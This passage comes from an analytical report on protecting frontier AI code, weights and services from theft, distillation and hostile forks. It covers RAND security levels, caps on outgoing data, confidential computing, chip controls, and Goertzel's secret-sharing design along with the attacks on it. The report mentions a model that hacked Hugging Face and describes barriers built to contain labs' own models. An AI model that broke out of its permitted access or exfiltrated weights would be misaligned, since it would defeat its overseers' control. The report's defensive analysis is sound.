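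The result also depends on how long secrecy can delay a rival that does its own research. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within two years. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, now trail the leading models by months. Leaks could explain this small gap, but so could distillation, published work and independent discovery. DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months, and there is no public evidence that it stole OpenAI's code. If rivals can find most methods for themselves in eight months, secrecy cannot delay them for much longer than that.

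A complete codebase is easier to protect than a single method. Other laboratories may discover the same method, but they are unlikely to recreate years of tested code and the fixes that make a large run work. A codebase is also much harder to give away in conversation. Few employees need all of it, so a laboratory can split the repository between teams and block large transfers to personal accounts without slowing most of its research. Even if Brundage is right that most individual ideas will leak, these measures could prevent a departing engineer from taking the whole codebase.

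## Access controls on weights, services and chips

A rival that gets the code still needs a trained model. It can steal the original model's weights, distil that model through its public service, or find enough chips to train its own. The developer can guard its weights and service, but control over chips belongs mostly to governments and the few companies that make chips or rent them out.

### Five levels of security for weights

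RAND's levels for protecting insights follow an earlier set for protecting weights, published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level (SL) to match each class, again with each level building on the one below.

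| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, logs and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, with approval from several people |
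| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and weights encrypted while in use |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, with everyone who enters supervised |

A laboratory at SL3 needs two independent layers of defence, one at SL4 needs four and one at SL5 needs eight. The numbers rise because stronger attackers are more likely to already know how to get through some of the layers.

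RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than the rest of a project. The files are large, and most staff only need to run the model, but many have to know its architecture. So a laboratory could protect its weights well and still lose the code a rival needs for a code-only fork.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said security was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and nobody has shown that a laboratory at SL5 would withstand a real attack.

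### The level laboratories meet now

Leading laboratories don't publish a RAND level for themselves, so outsiders have to estimate it. Lisa Thiergart guessed in *Security* in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which brings together laboratories, data-centre companies and security specialists to prepare for the highest level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

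Anthropic has described its protections in the most detail. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic aims to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop states that use previously unknown software flaws, and it says no other leading developer can. Its aims also exclude stopping "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined in February as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

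These are large exceptions, because a state is one of the few rivals able to make full use of a near-complete AGI codebase, and an insider with legitimate access is best placed to copy the weights along with the code. Anthropic's controls would still hinder both. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and staff with special privileges must log in again every hour. Even with a stolen password, an attacker cannot carry out sensitive operations from an unapproved network.

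Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it says it has achieved itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommendations name SL4 and call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, after one of its models had hacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code, designed so that breaking into one program would not by itself open a route to the internet. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI also planned to strengthen the encryption of Astra's weights. OpenAI did not give a RAND security level, but said the work had been very expensive and had delayed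 research. Many Astra workloads were still on hold when it published the account.

OpenAI built these barriers mainly to contain its own models. They should also hinder a human thief, who has to get data out through the same network.

### What work on the highest level has produced

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published by the SL5 Task Force in March 2026, describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside the network, each in a single building, hold the most sensitive models and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Other research takes place outside the enclaves but within the isolated network.

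This design would also protect against a code-only fork, because the training code would sit behind the same gap as the weights. However, far more people and programs need to use the code, so it would have fewer barriers than the weights.

The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It is unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 needs government help, such as counter-intelligence support, and that companies won't pay for protection that mostly benefits the public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

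Anthropic has tested part of such a system. In May 2026 it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It had not tested the physical security to match, but planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon. It aims to finish hardening its systems more broadly by July 2027.

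In the same document, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as 2027. If that happens, the models most worth stealing will exist a year or more before the defences designed to protect them.

### Limits on outgoing data

A laboratory can cap how much data leaves the place where it keeps its weights. The sum is simple:

days needed = size of the weights ÷ amount the thief can send out each day

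The cap works best if monitoring has a chance of catching the thief during the transfer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculate the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days. The table uses the illustrative 2-terabyte model from earlier, a 20-megabyte codebase and an assumed 2% daily chance of detection.

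| Thief can send out per day | Time to copy the weights | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time to copy the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2 days | 96% | 2 seconds |
| 100 gigabytes | 20 days | 67% | 17 seconds |
| 10 gigabytes | 200 days | 2% | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte | Over 5 years | Almost none | 29 minutes |

A cap can therefore make stealing weights over the network very hard, but it does almost nothing to protect the code.

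The lowest practical cap depends on the model's use. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example generate about 250,000 tokens a second, or 86 gigabytes of text a day at four bytes a token. A much lower cap would cut off paying customers. A site with 100 times as many chips would need a cap 100 times as high. A model used only for internal research can have a much tighter cap, particularly if it sends out its conclusions without its full reasoning, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest.

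Compression weakens these limits. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model 16-fold with little lasting damage after some retraining, and the same reduction would cut 200 days to under 13.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether caps on outgoing data were worthwhile. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others expected them to fail and to harm legitimate work. Anthropic limits outgoing data in its network, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, whereas SL4 requires a limit in the hardware, which an attacker cannot switch off by taking over a computer. Network caps do not stop an insider from carrying data out on a drive.

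### Weights that stay encrypted in use

Laboratories commonly encrypt weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to do calculations. A thief who has taken over the server can copy them at that moment. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

The chip's maker builds a secret key into the hardware. Before the chip receives any weights, it uses this key to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. A separate server checks the statement against an approved list and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the protected hardware. Someone who controls the rest of the chip's host machine can still copy the encrypted file, but even a rival with the full codebase can't use it without the decryption key.

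The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported the idea, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use. Thiergart and colleagues found that gaps remained in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and the maker's security promises don't cover physical attacks. An attacker might also extract the weights by combining several approved operations.

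Physical attacks are a practical concern. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated one called TEE.fail, using equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by reading the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and could then defeat Nvidia's checks. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the method suits a dishonest data-centre worker better than a remote hacker. It would be especially easy for a government that controlled the building.

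### Hidden marks

If prevention fails, a developer may want to prove that a model is stolen. It can change the weights in a secret pattern, by amounts too small to affect the model's answers, and later check a suspected copy for that pattern. This was the most attractive of the three defences Brown and colleagues tested, because it needed few resources and held up reasonably well against attempts to remove it.

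The owner needs the suspect model's weights to look for such a mark, and a rival running a stolen model on its own servers won't hand them over. A secret passphrase of the kind Banerjee suggests could help, because anyone who can prompt the model can try it. Either kind of proof is useful against a company that a court can punish, but of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

A watermark in a model's weights doesn't carry over to a fork that copies only the code, because the fork has new weights. It doesn't normally carry over to a distilled copy either, but a watermark in the original model's answers can. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that training a model on watermarked text leaves traces that statistical tests can detect, even when only a small part of the training text is watermarked.

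### Letting people use a model without holding it

Most leading developers sell structured access, in which a customer sends a prompt to the developer's servers and gets back an answer. The developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, but it loses this control over anyone who has the weights. Customers can't easily work out the weights from the answers. In 2024 researchers used ordinary queries to recover the final layer of some commercial models, but not the rest. The main way to copy a model through its service is distillation.

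#### Checking who the customer is

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government-issued ID to use some of its most advanced models through its API. Anthropic went further that September and barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from its services, wherever those companies were based.

These checks haven't kept determined laboratories out. The largest campaign Anthropic has described, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, took place in mid-2026, well after the ownership rule. Identity checks probably make distillation slower and more expensive, since proxy services have to keep finding new accounts, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

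#### Keeping the strongest models back

A developer can also offer its strongest model only to customers it chooses. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has more filters on its answers and is on general sale. Mythos 5 is available by invitation to organisations that protect important software.

Restricted release seems to work better than identity checks alone, since Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models. But every partner and contractor is another possible route to unauthorized access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which was accessible to them for about two weeks. Anthropic learned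 of the problem from an outside tip and shut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, and this kind of key would not have let them.

A competitor could have used those two weeks to collect answers, since some distillation campaigns have been no longer than that.

In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues against limiting advanced hacking abilities to a few selected organisations, because hospitals, software companies and local governments also have to defend themselves. It instead gives vetted defenders access to less restricted models. This helps more defenders, but the developer has more customers to check and more accounts that someone could misuse.

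#### Spoiling the answers for a student

Anthropic also alters the output customers see to make it less useful for training other models. It summarises the model's reasoning, and with Fable 5 it also began shortening the explanations that agents often write between actions. A smaller model rewrites any explanation of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. Customers can still follow the work, but a model trained on the output has less detail to learn from.

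Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on real transcripts, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The defences clearly reduced how much these models improved at programming and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. The company described its protection against deliberate evasion as "not yet highly robust". A fault had also weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after launch.

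Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker gets at least about 10,000 transcripts and its model improves on high-risk tasks. That threshold may be too high for some purposes. In the *s1* experiment described earlier, only 1,000 examples greatly improved a model's mathematics, although long programming tasks probably need more.

Detection improves when a developer can compare many requests over time, because each one may look harmless by itself. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers chose the service because it kept no data, and they may object.

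Controls on services can also make stealing the weights comparatively attractive. Anthropic expects this to happen as distillation gets harder and more expensive. A laboratory that tightens controls on only its services or only its weights may just change the method of theft.

### Why chips matter most for a code-only fork

None of these controls can stop a rival that already has the code and intends to train its own model. The rival can replace most of the data and hire experienced engineers, but chips are harder to get because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

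The number of chips a rival needs varies greatly with the kind of copy. At the utilisation assumed earlier, a Grok 4-sized training run takes 351 million H100-hours. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on the Claude answers Alibaba collected would take about 47,000. A thief with finished weights could hold the illustrative model on 25 chips. Limiting a rival to a few thousand chips would therefore stop it from repeating the large training run in any reasonable time, but not from distilling a model or using a stolen one on a modest scale.

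#### Export controls

The United States banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the ban to the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy on chip exports to China. It began to judge applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States, and the volume of any product going to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. The department still presumed refusal for faster chips such as Blackwell.

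The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, so this change matters a great deal for a code-only fork. Reuters reported later that month that China had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them. Together, those chips could finish a Grok 4-sized training run in about 37 days. But Nvidia told investors in February that it had not yet earned any revenue from these sales and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

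There is some evidence that the controls have held Chinese developers back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. But the policy can change within months, and a rival may need the chips for only one training run, so the controls can't be relied on to stop it.

#### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one cluster, they could complete the Grok 4-sized run in about 104 days. But the chips went to many buyers, and a laboratory would have trouble collecting enough of them in one place.

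American court cases give firmer but smaller numbers. In November 2025 the Department of Justice charged four people over shipments that included 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. It said investigators had stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The next month it announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

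In a much larger case from March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. They say the group set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. If a server with eight H100s costs $400,000, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips. A rival with that many would still need four years for the Grok 4-sized training run, but it could run a stolen model on a very large scale.

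#### Renting chips abroad

A company can avoid smuggling chips by renting them in another country. American export rules mainly restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it over the internet. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They brought 4.8 petabytes of training data on 60 hard drives, each easily large enough to hold a stolen codebase, and planned to take the finished model home.

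The Financial Times reported a larger arrangement in December 2025, in which Tencent had access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips owned by Datasection, a Japanese company. If Blackwell chips are about 2.3 times as fast as H100s, all 15,000 would take about 14 months to finish the Grok 4-sized training run.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as well as shipments of them. A complete ban on remote access might not be the best use of that power, because rented chips could be safer than sold ones if the cloud company knows who its customer is and is willing to act. The company can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and can cut the customer off partway through a months-long training run. It has no such control over smuggled chips.

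#### Checking where a chip is

A location check would help to catch smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the time taken sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company in southern Malaysia buys a chip, and the trusted server is in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. Relaying the message through another computer only adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip or leave a working chip behind.

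Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. A voluntary check would do little to stop smugglers, who won't install it. A compulsory check couldn't locate a chip that its owner had disconnected, though inspectors would know from the missing signal which buyer to visit. It also wouldn't identify who is using a chip, so the rented servers in Malaysia and Japan would pass.

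China might also respond by buying fewer American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, contained tracking or a remote off switch. Nvidia said the chip had neither.

### How long chip controls can last

Domestic production is the most obvious way around the controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year, falling to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's output grew. Even 2% could be enough for one project. The five developers in the earlier table were using about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 2% of that would be 120,000, enough for a Grok 4-sized training run in four months. Getting the chips to work together may be harder than producing them, as DeepSeek found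 when it tried to train on Huawei's chips.

Falling compute needs are a more lasting problem. If they fall threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a rival limited to 10,000 H100s that started two years from now could match today's large run in about 160 days. Chip controls therefore only delay a code-only fork, though the delay is valuable if defenders use it.

The last objection is that a rival could spread training over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that groups of chips could train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results, which cut communication between them about 500-fold. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, with up to 112 H100s on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a Grok 4-sized run would need more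 than 8,000 times as much compute. Later distributed runs have been bigger, and a government could use its own fast cables to connect a few sites of 10,000 chips each much more easily than volunteers can connect their chips over the internet.

Spreading the work across sites makes a project harder to find but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so it weakens efforts to spot large data centres more than it weakens limits on how many chips a country can get.

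| Control | Code-only fork | Code with stolen weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Helps if the code is inside it too | Strong, but still at an early stage | No effect if the model is also on public sale |
| Cap on outgoing data | Almost no effect | Strong against hackers, weaker after compression | No effect |
| Weights encrypted in use | No effect | Strong, except against physical attack | No effect |
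| Hidden mark in the weights | No effect | Helps to prove theft afterwards | Little effect unless the answers are marked too |
| Identity checks and altered answers | No effect on the training run | No effect | Slow it down and make it less useful |
| Restricted release | No effect on the training run | No effect | Strong while no account or key leaks |
| Chip export controls | Strong for a year or two | Limit how many copies can run | Little effect |
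| Chip location checks | Make smuggling harder | Little effect on a small operation | Little effect |

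## Open projects and designs that resist forking

Some AGI projects publish their code, so a rival can fork them without stealing anything. Secrecy can then protect only the trained model and the data, if the project withholds them. The people who run these projects know this, and most think hiding the code would be worse.

### The case for publishing

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early case for publishing AI designs in *Open Source AI* (2008). He argued that whoever designs a superhuman AI acts for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and will be strongly tempted to serve themselves instead. Publishing the design lets everyone else watch for this. It also lets many more people look for mistakes, which mattered to Hibbard because he doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AI would stay friendly as it changed.

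Governments keep the details of nuclear weapons secret, arguably to everyone's benefit, but Hibbard thought this a poor comparison for AI. He argued that a small group gains little by using nuclear weapons, because it would destroy the economy it lives on, but could become richer and more powerful by using an AI selfishly.

Hibbard accepted that malicious or incompetent people might build harmful AIs from a published design. He argued that competent, well-meaning people, backed by the resources of democratic governments, would build better AIs first and use them to stop the harmful ones. This would take time, and Hibbard thought there might be years or even decades between human-level AI and an explosive rise in intelligence, because a mind has to learn from experience of the world. Now that AI agents do part of the research at leading laboratories, it would be unwise to count on such a long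 interval.

Goertzel and Pitt also distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. They warned that outsiders might subvert such a group's leaders or take the system by force. They added that plenty of dangerous technical knowledge was already public, but terrorists made little use of it because few of them had the skill to turn it into working systems. This was a good point in 2012, but coding agents can now supply some of the missing skill. Goertzel and Pitt did not claim to have settled the matter, and they called neither approach a panacea.

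Four years later, Goertzel argued in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that the answer depends partly on what AGI turns out to be. If it rests on one simple trick, a trustworthy group has some reason to keep the trick secret. If it combines many components that developers improve over years, the secrets will leak as staff change jobs, and a large community can do a lot to improve the components. Today's leading models fit the second description, except that a volunteer community can improve the code but can't easily pay for a $700 million training run.

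The Thousand Brains Project is building an AI system called Monty, based on a theory of how the brain's cortex works, and publishes its code for similar reasons. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a discussion on the project's forum, Viviane Clay said the team thought it unrealistic to expect a powerful technology to stay with one well-meaning group. Open code lets outsiders find bugs and develop defences, and the team publishes its research meetings early so that policymakers have time to prepare. The project also holds patents, which it promises not to enforce against people who use its ideas.

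Monty is still far from AGI, so publishing it now carries little risk. But Clay also says Monty doesn't need prohibitive amounts of computing. If Monty became an AGI, a chip shortage would not slow a hostile fork the way it would slow a fork of a large language model.

### When everyone can launch

People who download code can run it as well as inspect it. Critics of open-source AGI argue that a project with a nearly finished system gives up control over the launch when it shares the source. Each group with a copy can then change the system's goals and decide for itself whether the safety measures are good enough, so the hastiest group launches first.

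Suppose that n groups are able to launch the system, and that each has an independent chance p of doing so before it is safe. The chance that at least one launches too early is

P(early launch) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each group independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 5% for one group, 23% for five and 79% for thirty. For ten groups to be no more dangerous than one at 5%, outside scrutiny would have to cut each group's chance to about 0.5%. Only groups that can run the system add to the risk, so expensive training keeps their number low even if many others download the code.

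The formula can also support Hibbard's view, because it makes a closed project look safer only if its owner is about as careful as the others would be. A single secretive group with a 40% chance of launching too early is as dangerous as ten open groups with a 5% chance each. The dispute is therefore largely about whether secrecy makes a developer more careless, and by how much.

Supporters of open code also point out that forking can protect people. In 2010, developers who feared what Oracle would do with the office software OpenOffice forked it as LibreOffice, and users could switch to the new version. A fork lets users leave a bad supplier, but it doesn't stop someone else from running a harmful system. Having a good AI of one's own may help defend against such a system, though less against an engineered disease than against a software attack.

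The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader might then be unable to pause. He imagines a developer that has a working system but needs another six months to build and test ways of controlling it. If it took the six months, it could lose its lead to a less careful developer. A leader would find it just as hard to choose a safe design that ran a hundred times slower.

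The leader's margin depends largely on when rivals get the code. By the earlier estimate, a rival with a suitable cluster would need about ten months to train a copy from stolen code. If the theft happened just as the original was finished, the leader could spend six months on safety and still have four months to spare. But if the leader had published its code all along, rivals could have trained their own versions at the same time, leaving the leader no margin.

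Bostrom thinks openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But if hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could add that idea to the shared code and get ahead of everyone else. He also warns against relying on many AIs to keep one another in check, because systems built from the same code may have the same flaw.

Bostrom favours openness about safety methods and goals, and partial openness that lets outsiders supervise a project. For a near-complete codebase, this could mean that vetted reviewers read the code on the developer's machines but cannot take a copy. Fewer people would look for mistakes than if the code were public, and each reviewer could still leak something, but the project would get outside criticism without giving every competitor the code.

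### What a licence can do

Developers usually attach conditions to published code through a licence. The Thousand Brains Project chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code with almost no restrictions. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on its source code under the same terms.

Richard Stallman devised copyleft in the 1980s to allow forks while keeping them open. Under the GPL, a copyleft license, people must share their source code only if they distribute the program. A government that trained a model with GPL code and kept both for its own use would not have to share either. The related AGPL also applies to companies that let outside users interact with a modified program over a network, but it doesn't cover a fork that stays private.

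Even a company that followed the rules might reveal little. As Hatta explains, copyleft worked because the source code determined the program that people ran, but code alone doesn't determine a trained model.

AI has also made copyleft easier to escape. Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a widely used tool that detects a file's text encoding. In March 2026 he used a coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and replaced its copyleft licence with the MIT licence. A comparison with earlier versions found that less than 1.3% of the structure overlapped. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard could hardly claim to have started afresh after working on the old code for a decade. The dispute had not reached a court when Hatta wrote about it.

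Hatta expects only the largest systems to stay too complicated for AI to rewrite. A near-complete AGI codebase might be one of them, at least for a while, but a criminal group would ignore the licence and so wouldn't need to rewrite the code.

Hatta proposes reproducible builds instead of copyleft. A developer would publish every input so that anyone could rebuild the model exactly, which would expose lies about its training. But this would also make hostile forks easier, because it would give rivals the training data, which a copied codebase usually lacks.

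An open project can still influence its forks by continuing to release things that the people running them want. In the Thousand Brains discussion, a contributor described a video-game modification that he helped start in 2013 and released under the AGPL. More than a hundred communities eventually ran it, and some changed it in ways that made the game worse for players. His regular updates combined corrections with new features, and most communities accepted both because they were competing to have the latest version. A minority refused, which hardly matters in a game, but even one refusal could be too many with an AGI.

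### Goertzel's seven hinges

Goertzel hopes to use a much stronger form of this influence. He thinks that whether open or closed development is safer depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges.

| Hinge | Question |
|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need huge computing centres that governments can watch? |
| Observability | Can people tell what a near-AGI is doing, and whether someone has copied it? |
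| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed up gradually or suddenly? |
| Forkability | Can one group run a copy by itself, for its own purposes? |
| Lead-scaling | Does a large network keep pulling ahead of breakaway groups? |
| Offence–defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge both well-meaning and competent? |

The main danger of an easily forked AGI is that a person or group could leave with a copy. If the AGI works only as part of a larger network, the danger depends instead on who governs that network.

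Forkability matters especially for Goertzel's own project, Hyperon, an open-source framework that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that improve through artificial evolution. He wants to run it on ordinary computers around the world, coordinated by a blockchain called ASI:Chain. If he succeeds, limiting the supply of advanced chips won't hold back a fork, so doing that will require some other barrier.

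In the first part of his argument, Goertzel relied on what he calls a soft moat. A defector can copy Hyperon's code but not the live network, with its shared knowledge, many cooperating agents and their reputations, and the network would keep improving after the defector left. But Goertzel admitted that a determined state might rebuild enough of these advantages. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (Goertzel, 2026) therefore proposes a stronger barrier, which he calls cryptographic laterality.

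### A controller that nobody holds

At any moment, Hyperon's logic engine could take many reasoning steps, most of which lead nowhere. Inference control is the part of the system that chooses the next step. No simple rule does this well, so the system has to learn from a record of which choices worked. Goertzel expects a controller that has learned from many fields, such as biology and finance, to be much better than one that has learned from only one. He wants to divide this controller among many computers that can use it together without reassembling it in one place.

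The method starts with secret sharing. Suppose three parties want to store the number 42 without any of them knowing it. A trusted program picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 17 and 58, and then picks a third so that the last two digits of the total are 42. The third number is 67, because 17 + 58 + 67 = 142. Each party gets one number, called a share. Someone with the first two shares learns nothing about the secret, because the third could be anything from 0 to 99 and each possibility would give a different secret.

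The parties can also use secure multiparty computation to calculate with secrets that none of them can see. Suppose they hold a second secret, 30, in the same way. Each party adds its two shares, again ignoring the hundreds.

| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Total, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first secret | 17 | 58 | 67 | 42 |
| Shares of the second secret | 81 | 5 | 44 | 30 |
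| Sum of each party's shares | 98 | 63 | 11 | 72 |

When the parties reveal the bottom row, everyone learns that the secrets add up to 72, but not what each secret is. Multiplying two secrets takes more work because it combines shares held by different parties, who have to exchange disguised messages to get the result. Finding the highest of several scores takes further messages, and a controller has to do this whenever it compares possible steps.

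In this example, the secret is lost if one party disappears. A network whose computers come and go can instead use Shamir's method. *Giskard* (2026), a design for training AI across many computers, relies on this method. Any t + 1 shares can recover the secret, while t shares reveal nothing. With three parties and t = 1, any two can recover it, so the network can survive losing one computer, but an attacker needs to corrupt only two of the three.

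In Goertzel's design, the secret is everything the controller has learned. When the logic engine needs help with an important step, a group of computers combines its shares of the secret with information about the task and which sources are reliable. The calculation produces one narrow instruction, such as looking for a particular premise, merging two conclusions or refusing the task. No machine ever holds the complete controller, so a thief cannot copy it from any one of them.

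This method is slow, so most reasoning, including routine questions, would stay on ordinary machines. The most dangerous questions would need approval from a large group of computers and a human review. The makeup of the group would depend on the subject. A task that drew on biology and chemistry might need enough reputable computers from each field, plus independent checkers. Goertzel wants the reasoning itself to fail if these computers are missing, which would not happen if many machines took part but one of them did all the important work.

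He argues that this need not make the system much less capable, since there are many good ways to reason and developers can choose one that is hard to steal. If the best hard-to-steal design falls short of the best overall design by an amount ε, developers who choose safety give up at most ε in capability. This is true by definition, and nobody yet knows whether ε is small.

### The condition it has to meet

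Goertzel does not require that an attacker get nothing. He sets a limit on how capable the stolen parts can be. Let W be the live network, and let E be anything an attacker can extract or rebuild with a budget B in a time T. That includes the public code, a snapshot of the network's knowledge, an imitation of the controller, or all of these together. Cap measures how well a system performs a set of dangerous tasks, and θ_cat is the level at which a detached copy could help to cause a catastrophe. The condition is then

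highest Cap(E) within B and T < θ_cat < Cap(W)

The whole network may be more capable than the dangerous level, but the best copy an attacker can get with that much money and time must stay below it.

Only the most successful attack matters. Suppose the dangerous level is 40 on some scale and the network scores 90. The public code gives an attacker 20, and a stolen snapshot gives 30. If an imitation of the controller brings the total to 45, the condition fails, however good the cryptography is. A network that passes this year could fail later, because the same budget will buy more computing power and better open models to combine with the stolen parts.

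Nobody knows how capable a fork must be to be dangerous. The threshold could be low, since Goertzel concedes that a much weaker fork might be enough for a biological attack. If Hyperon's public code combined with an ordinary open model could already reach that threshold, protecting the controller would not prevent a catastrophe.

### How an attacker might get around it

Goertzel calls distillation the real remaining attack. The cryptography hides the controller but not its choices, so an attacker could pose as a user, observe the network's reasoning and train an imitation, as Chinese laboratories allegedly did with Claude. Goertzel's defences include limits on queries, planted test tasks, and a controller that depends on constantly changing information about the network.

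The last of these is hard to reconcile with his reason for valuing the controller. He expects the controller to be powerful because it learns habits of reasoning that work in many fields. Such habits should change slowly, which gives an imitator time to learn them. Information about which computers are reliable today is harder to copy, but a fork with its own computers may not need it.

An attacker could also join the network. Suppose the network chooses ten computers at random each day to hold the shares, and any six of them can recover the controller.

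| Share of the network's computers the attacker controls | Chance of getting six on a given day | Chance of succeeding within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 30% | 4.7% | Almost certain |

The attacker needs to succeed only once, and its computers can appear to follow all the rules while secretly combining their shares. One person can also pretend to be thousands of participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Larger groups and higher thresholds would help, as would a reliable system for checking identities and reputations. Goertzel acknowledges that his design depends on such a system, but building one for an open, worldwide network may be as hard as the cryptography.

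Ordinary mistakes could defeat the scheme too. Goertzel warns that a single debugging log containing the reassembled controller could undo the protection, much as one misplaced file exposed Claude Code.

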